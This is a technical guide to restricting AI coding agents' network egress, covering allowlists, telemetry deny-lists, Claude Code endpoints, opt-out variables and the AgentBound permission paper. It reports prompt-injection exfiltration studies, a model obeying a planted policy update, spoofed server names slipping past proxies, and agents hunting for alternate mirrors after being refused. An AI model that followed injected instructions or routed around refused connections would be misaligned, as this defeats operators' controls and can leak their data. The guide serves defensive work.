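# Controlling what AI agents' tools contact: combining documentation-based allowlists with telemetry deny-lists

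## Outbound traffic from AI agents, and the two lists that limit it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software, called tools, carries them out. A coding agent, for example, can read a repository, run shell commands and edit files until a test passes. Much of this work needs network access. Egress is the network traffic that leaves the environment where an agent and its tools run. Operators have reason to limit it because the kind of connection that fetches a package can also leak a password.

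People who run AI agents mostly use lists of destinations to limit what the agents' tools contact. An allowlist names the destinations that software may contact, and is used with default deny, the rule that all other destinations are off limits. A deny-list blocks the destinations it names and leaves all others open. A documentation-based allowlist contains the hosts that a tool's vendor says the tool needs. A telemetry deny-list contains hosts that receive telemetry, which is usage, performance or error data that software sends to its vendor or to a service the vendor uses. Microsoft's *Telemetry*, the page on data collection in the VS Code editor, divides telemetry into crash reports, reports of errors that do not crash the program, and data on how people use features.

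### One task and its connections

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a JavaScript project. The agent program connects to the host that serves the language model and sends the request and any files the model has to read. The model returns a command to install a missing package. A shell runs the command, and the package manager, a child process of that shell, connects to a registry such as registry.npmjs.org. The agent may also use an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. The MCP server runs as a separate process and may make its own connections, for instance to an issue tracker. Meanwhile, the agent program, or an editor extension beside it, reports usage and errors to a telemetry host.

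Real runs look similar, with more activity at the start. StepSecurity, a security company, recorded the connections made during one run of GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Before any coding began, two Node.js processes started MCP servers. One process called a Copilot host, and the other downloaded ten packages from the npm registry. A git process then contacted github.com.

Many network controls cover only the connections made by certain processes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional sandbox that restricts network access only for shell commands and their child processes, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Similarly, GitHub says Copilot's firewall does not cover MCP servers or setup steps. In the JavaScript example, a control of this kind covers only the package download. Even vendors can be unclear about which connections come from inside the sandbox.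 According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Desktop, Claude Code's usage telemetry leaves from outside the agent's sandbox, but according to another Anthropic page, it leaves from inside, and the receiving host is added to the allowlist automatically.

### What each enforcement point can see

An enforcement point is the component that decides on a connection. Its position determines how finely a list can discriminate.

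| Enforcement point | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Name resolver | The host name that a program looks up | Whether the program then connects, connections to a bare address, paths and content |
| Connection filter | Address, port and usually the server name | Paths and content, and whether the server name matches the service actually reached |
| Decrypting proxy | Host, path, method and content | Traffic that does not pass through it |

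Before connecting, a program normally uses a name resolver to look up the numeric (IP) address for a host name. The resolver can withhold the address, but this doesn't stop a program that already has it. A connection filter, typically a firewall, allows or blocks the connection itself. If the connection uses TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, the filter can usually read the Server Name Indication (SNI), a host name that the client sends unencrypted during setup. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on the Kubernetes platform, rejects rules based on IP addresses because addresses change, and requires rules based on host names instead.

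However, the client supplies the SNI and can give a false name. The same weakness affects a proxy that does not decrypt traffic, such as the one built into Claude Code's sandbox, which allows or blocks connections based on the host name the client requests. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the allowlist, and advises operators who need a stronger guarantee to install a decrypting proxy.

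A decrypting proxy accepts the client's encrypted connection, decrypts the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. Clients must trust the proxy's certificate. The training sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* (2026) use such a proxy, which applies ordered rules on host, path and HTTP method and denies any request that no rule matches. Rules on path and method are useful when one host serves many things. For example, the public proxy for Go packages also serves later versions of the repository an agent is working on, and a rule on the host alone can only allow or block everything on it. However, the operator also holds a readable copy of all the traffic. When McCanna, in *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, put a decrypting proxy in front of Claude Code, the capture included calls to the model, telemetry bound for the monitoring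 company Datadog, and the full text of fetched web pages.

Encrypted traffic still reveals some information to an observer who lacks such a proxy. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a classifier that identified which agent produced an encrypted traffic trace, with an F1-score of 0.866 (the score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Identifying the agent may help with monitoring, but it does not reveal destinations that an operator could put on a list.

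None of the three enforcement points necessarily identifies the program making a connection, but some systems add that information. In NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, each rule pairs a set of destinations with a set of programs, and the proxy looks up the program behind each connection before allowing or denying it. A rule written for the agent program therefore doesn't give a package manager access. But the same reference puts Anthropic's model host and Claude Code's telemetry hosts in a single block, so the pairing does not by itself separate necessary traffic from telemetry.

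### Three things an operator may want to prevent

Routine data collection by a vendor involves no attacker, since the software is designed to send data to hosts the vendor chose. A documentation-based allowlist can let this data through, because vendors may document telemetry hosts along with the rest. For example, Anthropic's network requirements for Claude Code include two Datadog hosts that carry only optional telemetry. The telemetry deny-list blocks hosts like these. GitHub's *Network Permissions* reference page recommends blocked entries for purposes that include privacy against trackers, and gives them precedence over allowed entries.

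An allowlist with default deny can block telemetry that the vendor has not documented. In a 2026 forum post, *Cursor connects to multiple undocumented domains*, a user of the Cursor code editor reported connections to hosts missing from the list in the editor's own settings, including one named metrics.cursor.sh. If this one user's report is right, an allowlist copied from those settings would block the metrics host even if the operator didn't know it existed. The deny-list therefore matters most for telemetry that the vendor has disclosed and the operator has allowed. Product settings can also turn off some telemetry, but not all of it. Microsoft notes that VS Code's telemetry setting does not control extensions, which may collect their own data.

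In data theft through prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, hid instructions in a page's metadata and got an agent to send out sensitive data while its reply to the user looked harmless. They tested one small model, so their success rate is weak evidence about current products. Their comparison of defences is of more general interest. Controls at the system and network layers, including allowlisting, worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. A telemetry deny-list is nearly useless against this attack because the attacker can receive the data on a host that is not on any list of trackers.

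The allowlist is also limited because some permitted hosts accept uploads from anyone. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced the sandbox, said that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". The documentation is more careful, and so a better guide for anyone writing a list. It calls the sandbox an incomplete boundary and warns that a broad entry such as github.com can open a path for stolen data.

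An agent may also contact outside systems while pursuing its task, without any malicious instruction. GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent* distinguishes this from prompt injection by attributing leaks to "surprising behavior from Copilot, or malicious instructions given to it". An agent that oversteps may also cause a different kind of harm, damaging someone else's system rather than exposing the operator's data to a thief.

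A refused connection does not stop an agent from looking for another way, even when its work is legitimate. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks under restrictions that included an allowlist of 205 domains. Trials that ran into the network block averaged 10.5 refused connections. In one task the agents needed a statistics package from CRAN, the main archive for the R language. In 31 of 36 trials the proxy refused the request, and the agents tried mirror after mirror until they found the package in a permitted operating-system repository. Default deny is again the relevant control, since nobody can list in advance every system that an agent might try. The allowlist also has to be safe for whatever a persistent agent can do with the hosts on it, which is harder to check.

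### N, A and T

Let N be the set of hosts that a task needs, A the allowlist and T the telemetry deny-list. The effective policy is the set of destinations that software can reach after all lists and layers are applied. In the simplest combination, it is A minus T, the allowlist without the hosts on the deny-list. This assumes default deny and deny-overrides, the rule that a matching deny entry beats any matching allow entry. Products with several lists from different authors need further rules.

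The policy can go wrong in two ways. Over-blocking means refusing hosts that the task needs, which are those in N but not in A minus T. Excess reach means allowing hosts that the task does not need, which are those in A minus T but not in N.

In a hypothetical task, an agent works on a JavaScript project whose tests need a file from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Of the five hosts below, only huggingface.co is missing from the allowlist that Davidovich and colleagues used. The example also assumes that T contains every host that receives usage data.

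| Host | In N | In A | In T | Result under A minus T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| registry.npmjs.org | yes | yes | no | Permitted, correctly |
| huggingface.co | yes | no | no | Refused: over-blocking |
| http-intake.logs.datadoghq.com | no | yes | yes | Refused, correctly |
| sourceforge.net | no | yes | no | Permitted: excess reach |
| api.anthropic.com | yes | yes | yes | Refused: over-blocking |

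The last row shows a case that a list of host names cannot handle. Claude Code's usage telemetry goes to api.anthropic.com, the host that also answers calls to the model. Putting that host in T stops the agent from working at all, but leaving it out lets the telemetry through. The operator therefore has to use the product's own setting or a proxy that can distinguish the two kinds of request.

The table also shows two separate causes of over-blocking. A needed host may be missing from A, like huggingface.co, or T may remove it, like api.anthropic.com. In symbols:

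N \ (A \ T) = (N \ A) ∪ (N ∩ T)

where the backslash stands for "minus". Enlarging T can therefore never repair a missing entry. It reduces excess reach by the hosts that are in A and T but not in N, and it adds over-blocking for any host that is in all three sets. Where N and T have no host in common, T costs the task nothing.

N is harder to determine than A or T. Davidovich and colleagues derived it from the benchmark's reference solutions, 36 of which needed the network and used 30 domains between them. Their allowlist lacked 21 of these domains, but the network rules alone made only one task impossible, because an equivalent file was available from a permitted host in every other case. A task can therefore have several possible sets N, and counting blocked hosts overstates the number of tasks lost. Such a count can also miss increases in monetary cost. On the two tasks that the researchers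 examined closely, the median cost of a run roughly tripled under the full set of restrictions, which also limited file access and privileges. Nearly all of the increase came from building workarounds.

Most of the 205 entries on the same allowlist were unnecessary for the reference solutions. The list included hosts of Statsig, Sentry, Datadog and Honeycomb, services that collect usage, error or performance data. The researchers measured the drawbacks of restrictions but not the security gained, so their results can't be used to estimate how much harm the unnecessary entries would do.

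N also changes during a job. The *Avalon-M1* sandboxes can run setup under one policy and switch to a stricter one before the agent's first command. *Avalon-M1* also describes an audit mode in their proxy that logs what a policy would deny without blocking it. An operator can use this mode to find over-blocking before it breaks anything.

### When a second layer helps

Defence in depth means using more than one control against the same harm. A second control helps only if it stops something that the first lets through. When the allowlist A is already enforced under default deny, adding the deny-list T blocks only the hosts that are on both lists. T's other entries have no effect until someone widens A, perhaps with a wildcard that admits a whole family of hosts. Claude Code's sandbox has a setting for this case that blocks named domains even when a broader allowed pattern would cover them.

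*Permission Denied* uses a proxy to check the host name, a firewall rule to reject traffic that bypasses the proxy, and a check on the resolved address to stop a permitted name from leading into a forbidden address range. This arrangement is better than two proxies with copies of the same allowlist, because the added controls catch traffic that a name check would miss, while both proxies would apply the same bad entry.

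Layers can also share a list and still back each other up if they fail for different reasons. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) wrote an allowlist into the prompt of a test application, then planted a false policy update in a customer review. Six of seven models never fetched the forbidden address, but the seventh, Llama 3.3 70B, fetched it in all ten trials. A network rule with the same entries could still have blocked the connection, because it does not depend on whether the model believes the review. Only tests can show how independently real layers fail.

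A layer can also be absent unintentionally. A control fails open if it lets traffic through when it is missing or broken, and fails closed if it stops the traffic. If the sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can change a setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead. In the benchmark runs of Davidovich and colleagues, probes tested every restriction before the agent began, and if a probe failed, the researchers discarded the attempt and started again in a fresh sandbox.

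## Claude Code and Claude Science: documented endpoints and the telemetry among them

Anthropic's documentation lists the hosts that Claude Code contacts and asks operators to allow them in proxies and firewalls. It is the obvious source for the allowlist A, but it includes hosts used only for telemetry and has changed several times since 2025. Anthropic also documents Claude Science, a research application that comes with its own allowlist and a deny-list whose entries users cannot remove.

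### The documented hosts

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* listed seven hosts for Claude Code. The current documentation also lists registry.npmjs.org, for installs through npm or bun, and two Datadog intake hosts. The table gives the purposes as Anthropic describes them. Its last column applies when Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry serves the model.

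| Host | Stated purpose | Group | With a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | Requests to the Claude API | Model calls | Model calls go to the provider, but a check on web addresses remains |
| claude.ai | Sign-in with a claude.ai account | Sign-in | Sign-in goes to the provider |
| platform.claude.com | Sign-in with an Anthropic Console account | Sign-in | Sign-in goes to the provider |
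| downloads.claude.ai | Native installer and updater, plugin programs | Installation and updates | No change stated |
| storage.googleapis.com | Installer and updater before version 2.1.116 | Installation and updates | No change stated |
| registry.npmjs.org | Installation through npm or bun | Installation and updates | No change stated |
| bridge.claudeusercontent.com | Link to the Claude in Chrome extension | Optional feature | No change stated |
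| raw.githubusercontent.com | Release notes, plugin install counts | Optional feature | No change stated |
| Two Datadog intake hosts | Optional operational telemetry | Telemetry | Claude Code never contacts them |

Most operators can use a shorter list. A company with its own npm mirror doesn't need the public registry, and current versions of Claude Code don't need storage.googleapis.com. Omitting downloads.claude.ai is riskier. In May, Anthropic wrote that people who install through npm might not need that host. It now says only that they don't need it for the installer and updater. The host's other uses remain, and in May these included downloading plugin programs.

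Some features depend on the first three hosts in A even when a cloud provider serves the model, so an operator who removes those hosts may lose the features. Claude Code's WebFetch tool, which retrieves web pages, first checks the site's host name with api.anthropic.com. If a company chooses its provider in Anthropic's Enterprise Admin Console, developers who sign in to the organisation also need Anthropic hosts. When a company routes model calls through its own gateway, the check on whether fast mode is available always goes to api.anthropic.com, not the gateway.

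### What changed after 2025

According to the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sent data to two outside services: metrics on speed, reliability and usage to Statsig, and error logs to Sentry. Anthropic still named both in September 2025. By June 2026, according to the same page, the metrics went to Anthropic itself, while the error logs still went to Sentry. Anthropic added the Datadog hosts to the documentation later. In May 2026 the network page mentioned optional telemetry without giving a host.

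An allowlist from 2025 that includes a Statsig host no longer needs that entry. The same list lacks the Datadog hosts, but blocking them only stops some telemetry and doesn't affect the task. The lack of an entry for downloads.claude.ai may be more serious. Releases before 2.1.116 fetched their installer and updates from storage.googleapis.com, so a list written for them can leave a newer version unable to update.

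A deny-list written in 2025, by contrast, blocks Statsig and Sentry but lets through the Datadog traffic and the metrics that now go to Anthropic. The worst result comes when an operator updates the allowlist A from the current documentation but leaves the deny-list T unchanged. A then includes the Datadog hosts and T does not, so the combined policy permits telemetry that the old allowlist refused. Anyone who revises A therefore has to revise T at the same time.

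The defaults for cloud providers changed too. In 2025, Anthropic turned off all non-essential traffic by default for sessions on Bedrock and Google's Vertex. In the June 2026 version, error and feedback reports were still off for these sessions, but session quality surveys ran with every provider. Metrics could also be on by default if another platform embedded Claude Code and set a particular variable. An operator who chose a cloud provider partly because its defaults limited traffic would have had to check them again.

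Documentation may also lag behind the product. Speedscale, which sells tools for inspecting network traffic, published a capture of Claude Code's traffic in which usage events went to statsig.anthropic.com and detailed logs went to Datadog. The 2025 data-usage page did not mention Datadog. The capture is one company's analysis, and because it is undated, it cannot establish when the Datadog traffic began.

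Even a correct entry may be meant for a different program. In July 2026, Anthropic's *企業網路設定*, the Chinese edition of the network page, included the wildcard *.claudeusercontent.com, with the stated purpose of letting people view artifacts, the web pages that Claude produces, in a browser. The command-line program did not need it, so an operator who copied only the column of host names would have given the agent unnecessary access to every subdomain of claudeusercontent.com.

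One way to limit such errors is to generate the list from the product's settings. Claude Desktop has a configuration window that computes the hosts a deployment needs, updates the list when settings change, and exports it for a firewall team. Anthropic treats the window as authoritative and the tables it publishes as a static reference. Because the export follows the settings, the operator still has to look for telemetry hosts in it if telemetry is on.

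### How a copied list imports telemetry

A vendor's list covers the hosts its software contacts, including some that a given task does not need. Anthropic's page marks the Datadog hosts as optional, but a firewall that stores only host names has no way to treat optional hosts differently from required ones.

Coder's *Agent Firewall* provides an example. Coder makes software for running developers' workspaces, and its firewall limits what an agent in a workspace can reach. In May 2026 its minimal configuration for Claude Code had five entries, each with a comment:

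| Entry | Coder's label | Coder's stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| dev.coder.com | Required | The operator's own Coder deployment |
| api.anthropic.com | Required | The Claude API |
| statsig.anthropic.com | Required | Feature flags and analytics |
| claude.ai | Recommended | Web fetching and search |
| *.sentry.io | Recommended | Error tracking, to help Anthropic fix bugs |

Feature flags are settings that a vendor's server sends to installed copies of a program to turn features on or off. Coder's "Required" label for the Statsig host was doubtful even under the 2025 documentation, which offered a variable to turn Statsig off. By June 2026, Anthropic's data-usage page no longer mentioned Statsig. Coder's "Recommended" label for claude.ai may be too weak. The WebFetch check uses api.anthropic.com, and Anthropic says claude.ai is used for sign-in, so a developer who drops the claude.ai entry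 could be unable to sign in.

The syntax also matters when operators copy such a list. In Coder's rules, an entry for a plain domain covers the domain and all its subdomains, while one that starts with an asterisk covers only the subdomains. Coder's entry for claude.ai therefore permits downloads.claude.ai too. In a product that matches exact names, the same entry would block plugin downloads. Coder also adds the operator's list to a set of default URLs, so the configuration file alone does not list all of A.

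The entry *.sentry.io is wider than error reporting requires. Sentry collects errors for many customers, and the wildcard permits every host under its domain, including any that receive other customers' data. A malicious program in the workspace could therefore send data to an account unrelated to Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Science lists a single host, o1158394.ingest.us.sentry.io. The first part of the name looks like an account identifier. If it is, allowing only that host confines the traffic to one customer's account, but the documentation doesn't establish that Claude Code uses the same host.

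Allowing a Datadog host by its exact name may not limit which Datadog account receives the data. Datadog gives the intake host for logs as http-intake.logs followed by the domain of the Datadog site in use. That name doesn't identify a customer, so something else in the request must determine the account. If Claude Code's two Datadog hosts follow this pattern, allowing them also permits uploads to other accounts on the same site. It is safer to put them in T, since Anthropic describes their traffic as optional.

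### When telemetry and model calls share a host

When Speedscale captured the traffic, prompts went to api.anthropic.com and usage events went to statsig.anthropic.com, so a deny entry for the second host would have stopped the usage events without blocking prompts. After Anthropic began receiving the metrics itself, both kinds of traffic could go to the same host, and a deny-list of host names can't block one without the other.

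Anthropic's documentation gives good evidence that Claude Code now sends usage telemetry to the same host as its API requests. The Claude Desktop documentation lists api.anthropic.com as the destination for Claude Code's telemetry, and the network page lists the same host for Claude API requests. This evidence has a small gap, because the statement about telemetry appears in instructions for companies that use a cloud provider, while the general data-usage page names only "Anthropic" as the recipient. It is still very likely that the command-line program sends telemetry to api.anthropic.com when it calls Anthropic's models directly, because in May 2026 the network page listed no separate host for metrics, although metrics were on by default.

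The problem is smaller with a cloud provider, because the model calls go elsewhere. The operator can then block api.anthropic.com if no other feature in use depends on it. Claude Desktop has settings for turning off six kinds of connection to Anthropic. With all six off, the only remaining Anthropic host is downloads.claude.ai, and an offline installer removes the need for that one too. However, a copy that gets its configuration from the Enterprise Admin Console still contacts api.anthropic.com at every launch and, by default, every ten minutes.

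Blocking api.anthropic.com also affects WebFetch. Before retrieving a page, WebFetch sends the site's host name to api.anthropic.com, which checks it against a list of unsafe sites. Anthropic says the tool does not send the full address or the page's contents, but Anthropic still learns which sites an agent visits. An operator who blocks the host must also set skipWebFetchPreflight to true, or WebFetch requests will fail. WebFetch then retrieves pages without the safety check, but a default-deny allowlist reduces this loss by limiting WebFetch to sites the operator has already approved.

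The previous section mentioned Anthropic's two accounts of whether this telemetry leaves from inside the agent's sandbox, which date from different months. In July 2026, Anthropic added the entry automatically, so a choice about data collection widened what the agent could reach. Under the current arrangement, only the company's perimeter firewall has to permit the host for telemetry.

### Opt-out variables

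The simplest way to separate traffic on a shared host is to turn off telemetry in the program itself. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes several variables that do this. An environment variable is a named value that a program inherits when it starts. The effect of setting one of these to 0 depends on the variable.

| Variable | What it turns off | Effect of the value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DISABLE_TELEMETRY | Usage telemetry and fetching of feature flags | Both stay off |
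| DO_NOT_TRACK | The same | Both stay on |
| DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING | Error reports | Error reports stay off |
| CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC | Telemetry, error reports, automatic updates, release notes, feedback and several checks | All of these stay off |
| DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK | Fetching of feature flags | Fetching stays on |

For three of the variables, Claude Code checks only whether a value exists. Setting DISABLE_TELEMETRY to 0 therefore turns telemetry off, although most people would read "disable = 0" as leaving it on. Anyone who misreads it this way shares less data than they intended. Assuming that all the variables work alike is dangerous, because an administrator who notices that DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0 stops telemetry, and then replaces it with DO_NOT_TRACK=0, turns telemetry back on.

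Opting out disables some functions. Without feature flags, developers can't use Remote Control or read comments on artifacts, among other features. The broadest switch also stops automatic updates, so the operator has to distribute security fixes some other way. Someone who wants only to stop data collection can set DISABLE_TELEMETRY and DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING and leave updates on. However, Anthropic names the broadest switch as the way to turn off traffic to the Datadog hosts. Putting those hosts in T blocks that traffic while leaving updates on.

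The operator has to trust that the variable works in Anthropic's program and make sure that it reaches the program. A value in a settings file replaces one from the shell. For the three variables that accept any value, an empty value counts as unset. Under these rules, an empty entry in a project's settings file could cancel a developer's opt-out, unless Anthropic makes an exception for that variable. Administrators can prevent this with managed settings, which override user and project files.

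Background agents can also miss a setting. One supervisor process runs all of them and inherits its environment from the shell that started it. Anthropic warns that proxy variables exported in a different shell silently fail to reach these agents, and the same would apply to a telemetry opt-out exported there. If the operator enforces network rules at the proxy and relies on a shell variable to send traffic to it, the agents can bypass it. A firewall that refuses direct connections would block that traffic. Anthropic advises putting the variables in a settings file.

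Listing the Datadog hosts in T backs up the opt-out variable, because the firewall blocks those hosts even if Claude Code never reads the variable. The firewall can't do the same for telemetry sent to api.anthropic.com while the agent depends on that host.

### Filtering by path

The other remedy for a shared host is a decrypting proxy that filters by path, the part of a web address after the host name. Coder's rules can specify a host, a method and a path, and GitHub's agent firewall can also filter by path. For direct model calls, an operator might permit only the path that carries prompts, which was /v1/messages in Speedscale's capture.

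Claude Code can work with such a proxy. By default it trusts the operating system's certificates as well as its own bundled set. Copies installed through npm need Node 22.15 or later to read the system's certificates, and on older versions of Node the operator has to supply the proxy's certificate separately.

Writing a path-level rule is harder. Anthropic tells Claude Desktop operators to allow traffic by host name and says that they need no path-level rules. That is sensible advice for keeping the application running, but operators who want path-level rules must work out the paths from observed traffic. A rule that permits only /v1/messages may also block the WebFetch check or another request that a feature needs. Anthropic can also move telemetry to a different path in any release, or include usage data in the same request as the prompt, where no path rule could separate them.

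Unlike the variables, path filtering does not depend on the program obeying a setting. But the operator must trust the proxy with readable prompts and source code, and trust the vendor to keep telemetry on a separate path. For most operators, the vendor's switch is the better first measure. A proxy can then check whether the switch works. Coder's audit log, for example, records the method and full URL of each request and, for permitted requests, the matching rule. The operator can use it to investigate any requests to unexplained paths on api.anthropic.com that continue after an opt-out.

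### Claude Science

Claude Science searches the scientific literature and runs analysis code. Anthropic's *Network requirements* (July 2026 version) divides its hosts into those the application connects to, those the analysis sandbox may reach, and those a user's browser loads. This division is useful because each group passes through a different control. For example, the sandbox has its own filtering proxy, while the company's web-filtering policy governs the browser. Combining the groups into one list would give the analysis code access to hosts that only the browser needs.

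The sandbox allowlist has groups for packages, genomics, proteins, literature and clinical research. Users can turn off any group except packages, and can add domains. In July, organisations could manage the list only through a configuration file on each device. They can now manage it for all users at once, with a switch for each domain. When they do, users can see the list but not change it, and Claude Science ignores domains that users or configuration files had added.

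The two arrangements also differ in whether removed hosts can be restored. If a company provides its own mirror for Python packages, Claude Science removes the public Python hosts from the allowlist. On a device with its own configuration file, an administrator can override the removal by adding those hosts again. Under organisation management, the hosts stay unreachable even if someone switches them on. Traffic to the mirror during environment builds bypasses the outbound proxy, so an auditor who reads only the proxy's logs will miss it.

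The always-blocked list covers common routes for moving data out of an organisation, a different risk from the one a telemetry deny-list addresses. These routes include anonymous upload and paste services, chat and webhook addresses that accept data without an account, and services that open tunnels into a private network. Neither users nor configuration files can remove an entry. The list applies only inside the sandbox, so the application itself can still fetch updates from storage.googleapis.com, a host that the sandbox blocks.

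Cloud storage providers let customers name a bucket, the container for their files, either in the path or in the host name. The sandbox blocks the path form because a rule allowing the shared host would permit every customer's bucket. Users can add a host name that contains one particular bucket. Likewise, an account-specific Sentry host is safer than *.sentry.io because it doesn't permit other customers' accounts.

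The sandbox treats GitHub more loosely, since its package group includes github.com and two wildcards for related hosts. In July, Anthropic stated that Claude Science used these domains only for packages published as GitHub releases and for importing skills, which are add-on instructions for Claude. According to the current documentation, code run by Claude can also reach GitHub, for instance to clone a repository or push changes to one. A host entry permits access to everything the host offers, so the stated purposes never limited how the domains could be used. An organisation that manages the list can now switch the GitHub domains off.

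Claude Science's telemetry changed within a few months as well. In July its crash reporting was off and needed no allowlist entry. The current version can send error reports to the Sentry host named earlier, and blocking that host affects nothing else. Usage analytics are harder to block separately, because in July they went to claude.ai, which also handled sign-in. Blocking claude.ai would have locked users out, so the practical control was the product's telemetry setting.

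### A minus T for Claude Code

The final table applies both lists to a Claude Code installation. A contains the documented hosts from the first table and the Statsig and Sentry entries from Coder's example. T contains every host or family of hosts that receives, or used to receive, Claude Code's telemetry. T has to contain the same *.sentry.io wildcard as A, because subtracting only one Sentry host would leave all the others open.

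| Host | In T | Result under A minus T | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | yes | Refused, which stops direct model calls | For direct calls, remove it from T and use the opt-out variables. With a cloud provider, keep it in T if no feature needs it, and turn off the WebFetch check |
| claude.ai | no | Permitted | Keep it for sign-in with claude.ai accounts |
| platform.claude.com | no | Permitted | Keep it for sign-in with Console accounts |
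| downloads.claude.ai | no | Permitted | Keep it for the native installer, updates and plugins |
| storage.googleapis.com | no | Permitted | Remove it from A unless an old version still needs it |
| registry.npmjs.org | no | Permitted | Keep it for npm or bun installations without a mirror, or if the project needs it |
| bridge.claudeusercontent.com | no | Permitted | Remove it from A if nobody uses the Chrome extension |
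| raw.githubusercontent.com | no | Permitted | Remove it from A if nobody needs release notes, install counts or other files from it |
| Two Datadog intake hosts | yes | Refused | Leave them in T as a backup to the opt-out |
| statsig.anthropic.com | yes | Refused | Remove it from A as well |
| *.sentry.io | yes | Refused | Remove it from A as well |

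## AgentBound: generating permissions for tool servers from their source code

Anthropic publishes a list of the hosts Claude Code needs to reach, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives server developers no standard way to declare what access their servers need. Many MCP servers run as child processes of the agent program and inherit its access to files, credentials and the network. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) propose giving each server a manifest, a short file that lists its permissions. A language model writes the manifest from the server's source code and documentation, and a container enforces it without changes to the server.

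### A permission model borrowed from Android

Android apps declare in a manifest which protected functions they use, such as the internet or the camera. To adapt this model to tool servers, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched the actions in them to Android permissions. They compared the result with Apple's permission model for macOS, dropped entries specific to phones, merged others, and added entries for desktop resources such as environment variables and the clipboard. The final list has 18 capabilities.

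Only one of the 18, mcp.ac.network.client, covers outgoing internet connections, and it doesn't specify a host, so a server that calls a single weather service has the same entry as one that fetches any web page. An agent starting the server for the first time has to turn this general capability into a runtime permission for an exact address, which the user approves. If a host never changes, the developer or the generator can also write it into the manifest, which then works much like a manufacturer's machine-readable network description for a household device. If the agent asks for a kind of permission that the manifest doesn't declare, the sandbox stops the run.

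### From source code to a running container

The generator first uses OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to read the repository and draft a manifest, with a written reason for each capability. It produces five drafts because the model's output varies between runs. The larger gpt-5 then merges the drafts into one manifest and can check them against the code. Automatic validation rejects any capability outside the vocabulary.

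To keep the input short, the generator ignores dependency files. This probably matters little for identifying general capabilities, since a server that uses a network library usually shows it in its own code. But the generator can miss host names, because a library can contact a host that appears nowhere in the server's own files.

AgentBound enforces the permissions with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. The container first installs the server's package from npm or PyPI. It then looks up the IP address of each permitted host, adds firewall rules for those addresses, and blocks all other traffic. The firewall therefore doesn't restrict what the package does during installation. If a host's IP address changes during a long session, the server loses access to it, which is the problem that led *Containing the Autonomous Operator* to reject IP addresses. Where several services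 share an address, a rule that allows one also allows the others.

The container adds little delay. In tests of five servers on macOS and Debian Linux, it added 89 to 433 milliseconds to startup, not counting download and installation. After startup, it added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and 0.29 on Debian.

### What the 80.9% counts

Bühler and colleagues took the 300 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars from the PulseMCP directory and could download 296. They generated two manifests for each, one with their own permission vocabulary and one with Android's, for a total of $99.25. With their own vocabulary, 83.1% of the manifests included outgoing network access, 79.6% included reading environment variables, and 74.1% included reading files. With Android's vocabulary, 90.5% included internet access. Part of that difference may be because Android's permission also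 covers incoming connections.

According to the abstract, policies "can be generated automatically from source code with 80.9% accuracy". This figure comes from a survey in which the researchers posted manifests as GitHub issues on 96 of the projects and asked developers whether the capabilities were correct and complete. About three quarters of the issues got no reply. The published percentages correspond to 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 open discussions, and the reported accuracy is the share of the 21 final verdicts that were acceptances. Even if the developers who replied were typical, so few verdicts give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 92%.

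Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each, and compared them with the generated ones.

| | Developers' verdicts | Comparison with handwritten manifests |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 21 servers | 48 servers |
| Unit of the reported accuracy | Whole manifest | Single capability |
| Reported accuracy | 80.9% | 96.4% (787 of 816) |
| Manifests with no error | 17 of 21 (81%) | 28 of 48 (58%) |
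| Missing capabilities | None reported | 23 |
| Surplus capabilities | Some reported | 6 |
| Host names checked | No | No |

The 96.4% figure is less impressive than it looks because it is calculated over 17 capabilities per server, one fewer than in the published vocabulary, and most servers need only three or four. A manifest that granted nothing would therefore match the handwritten version on about four-fifths of the entries. The generator got the whole manifest right for 58% of the servers.

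The developer survey and the manual comparison also found different kinds of error. No developer named a missing capability, so the study reports a recall of 100% for the survey, but most errors in the manual comparison were omissions. The manual result is more believable on this point, because a developer who receives a list may object to a wrong entry more readily than notice a missing one. The manual comparison found 6 surplus and 23 missing capabilities. Surplus entries lower precision and missing ones lower recall, so recall should be lower than precision, but the study reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96. Averaging server by server might explain the reversal.

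Neither check measured how well the generator finds hosts. The survey deliberately left out host entries, and the manual comparison covered only capabilities. An operator therefore can't use 80.9% to estimate how much of an MCP server's allowlist A the generator would get right.

### Equal accuracy, unequal safety

Even an accuracy figure for hosts would omit something an operator needs to know. Suppose an MCP server connects an agent to a project tracker, and two policies each misclassify one of five hosts.

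| Host | Needed | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.tracker.example | yes | permitted | permitted |
| login.tracker.example | yes | permitted | permitted |
| files.tracker.example | yes | refused | permitted |
| docs.tracker.example | no | refused | refused |
| paste.example | no | refused | permitted |

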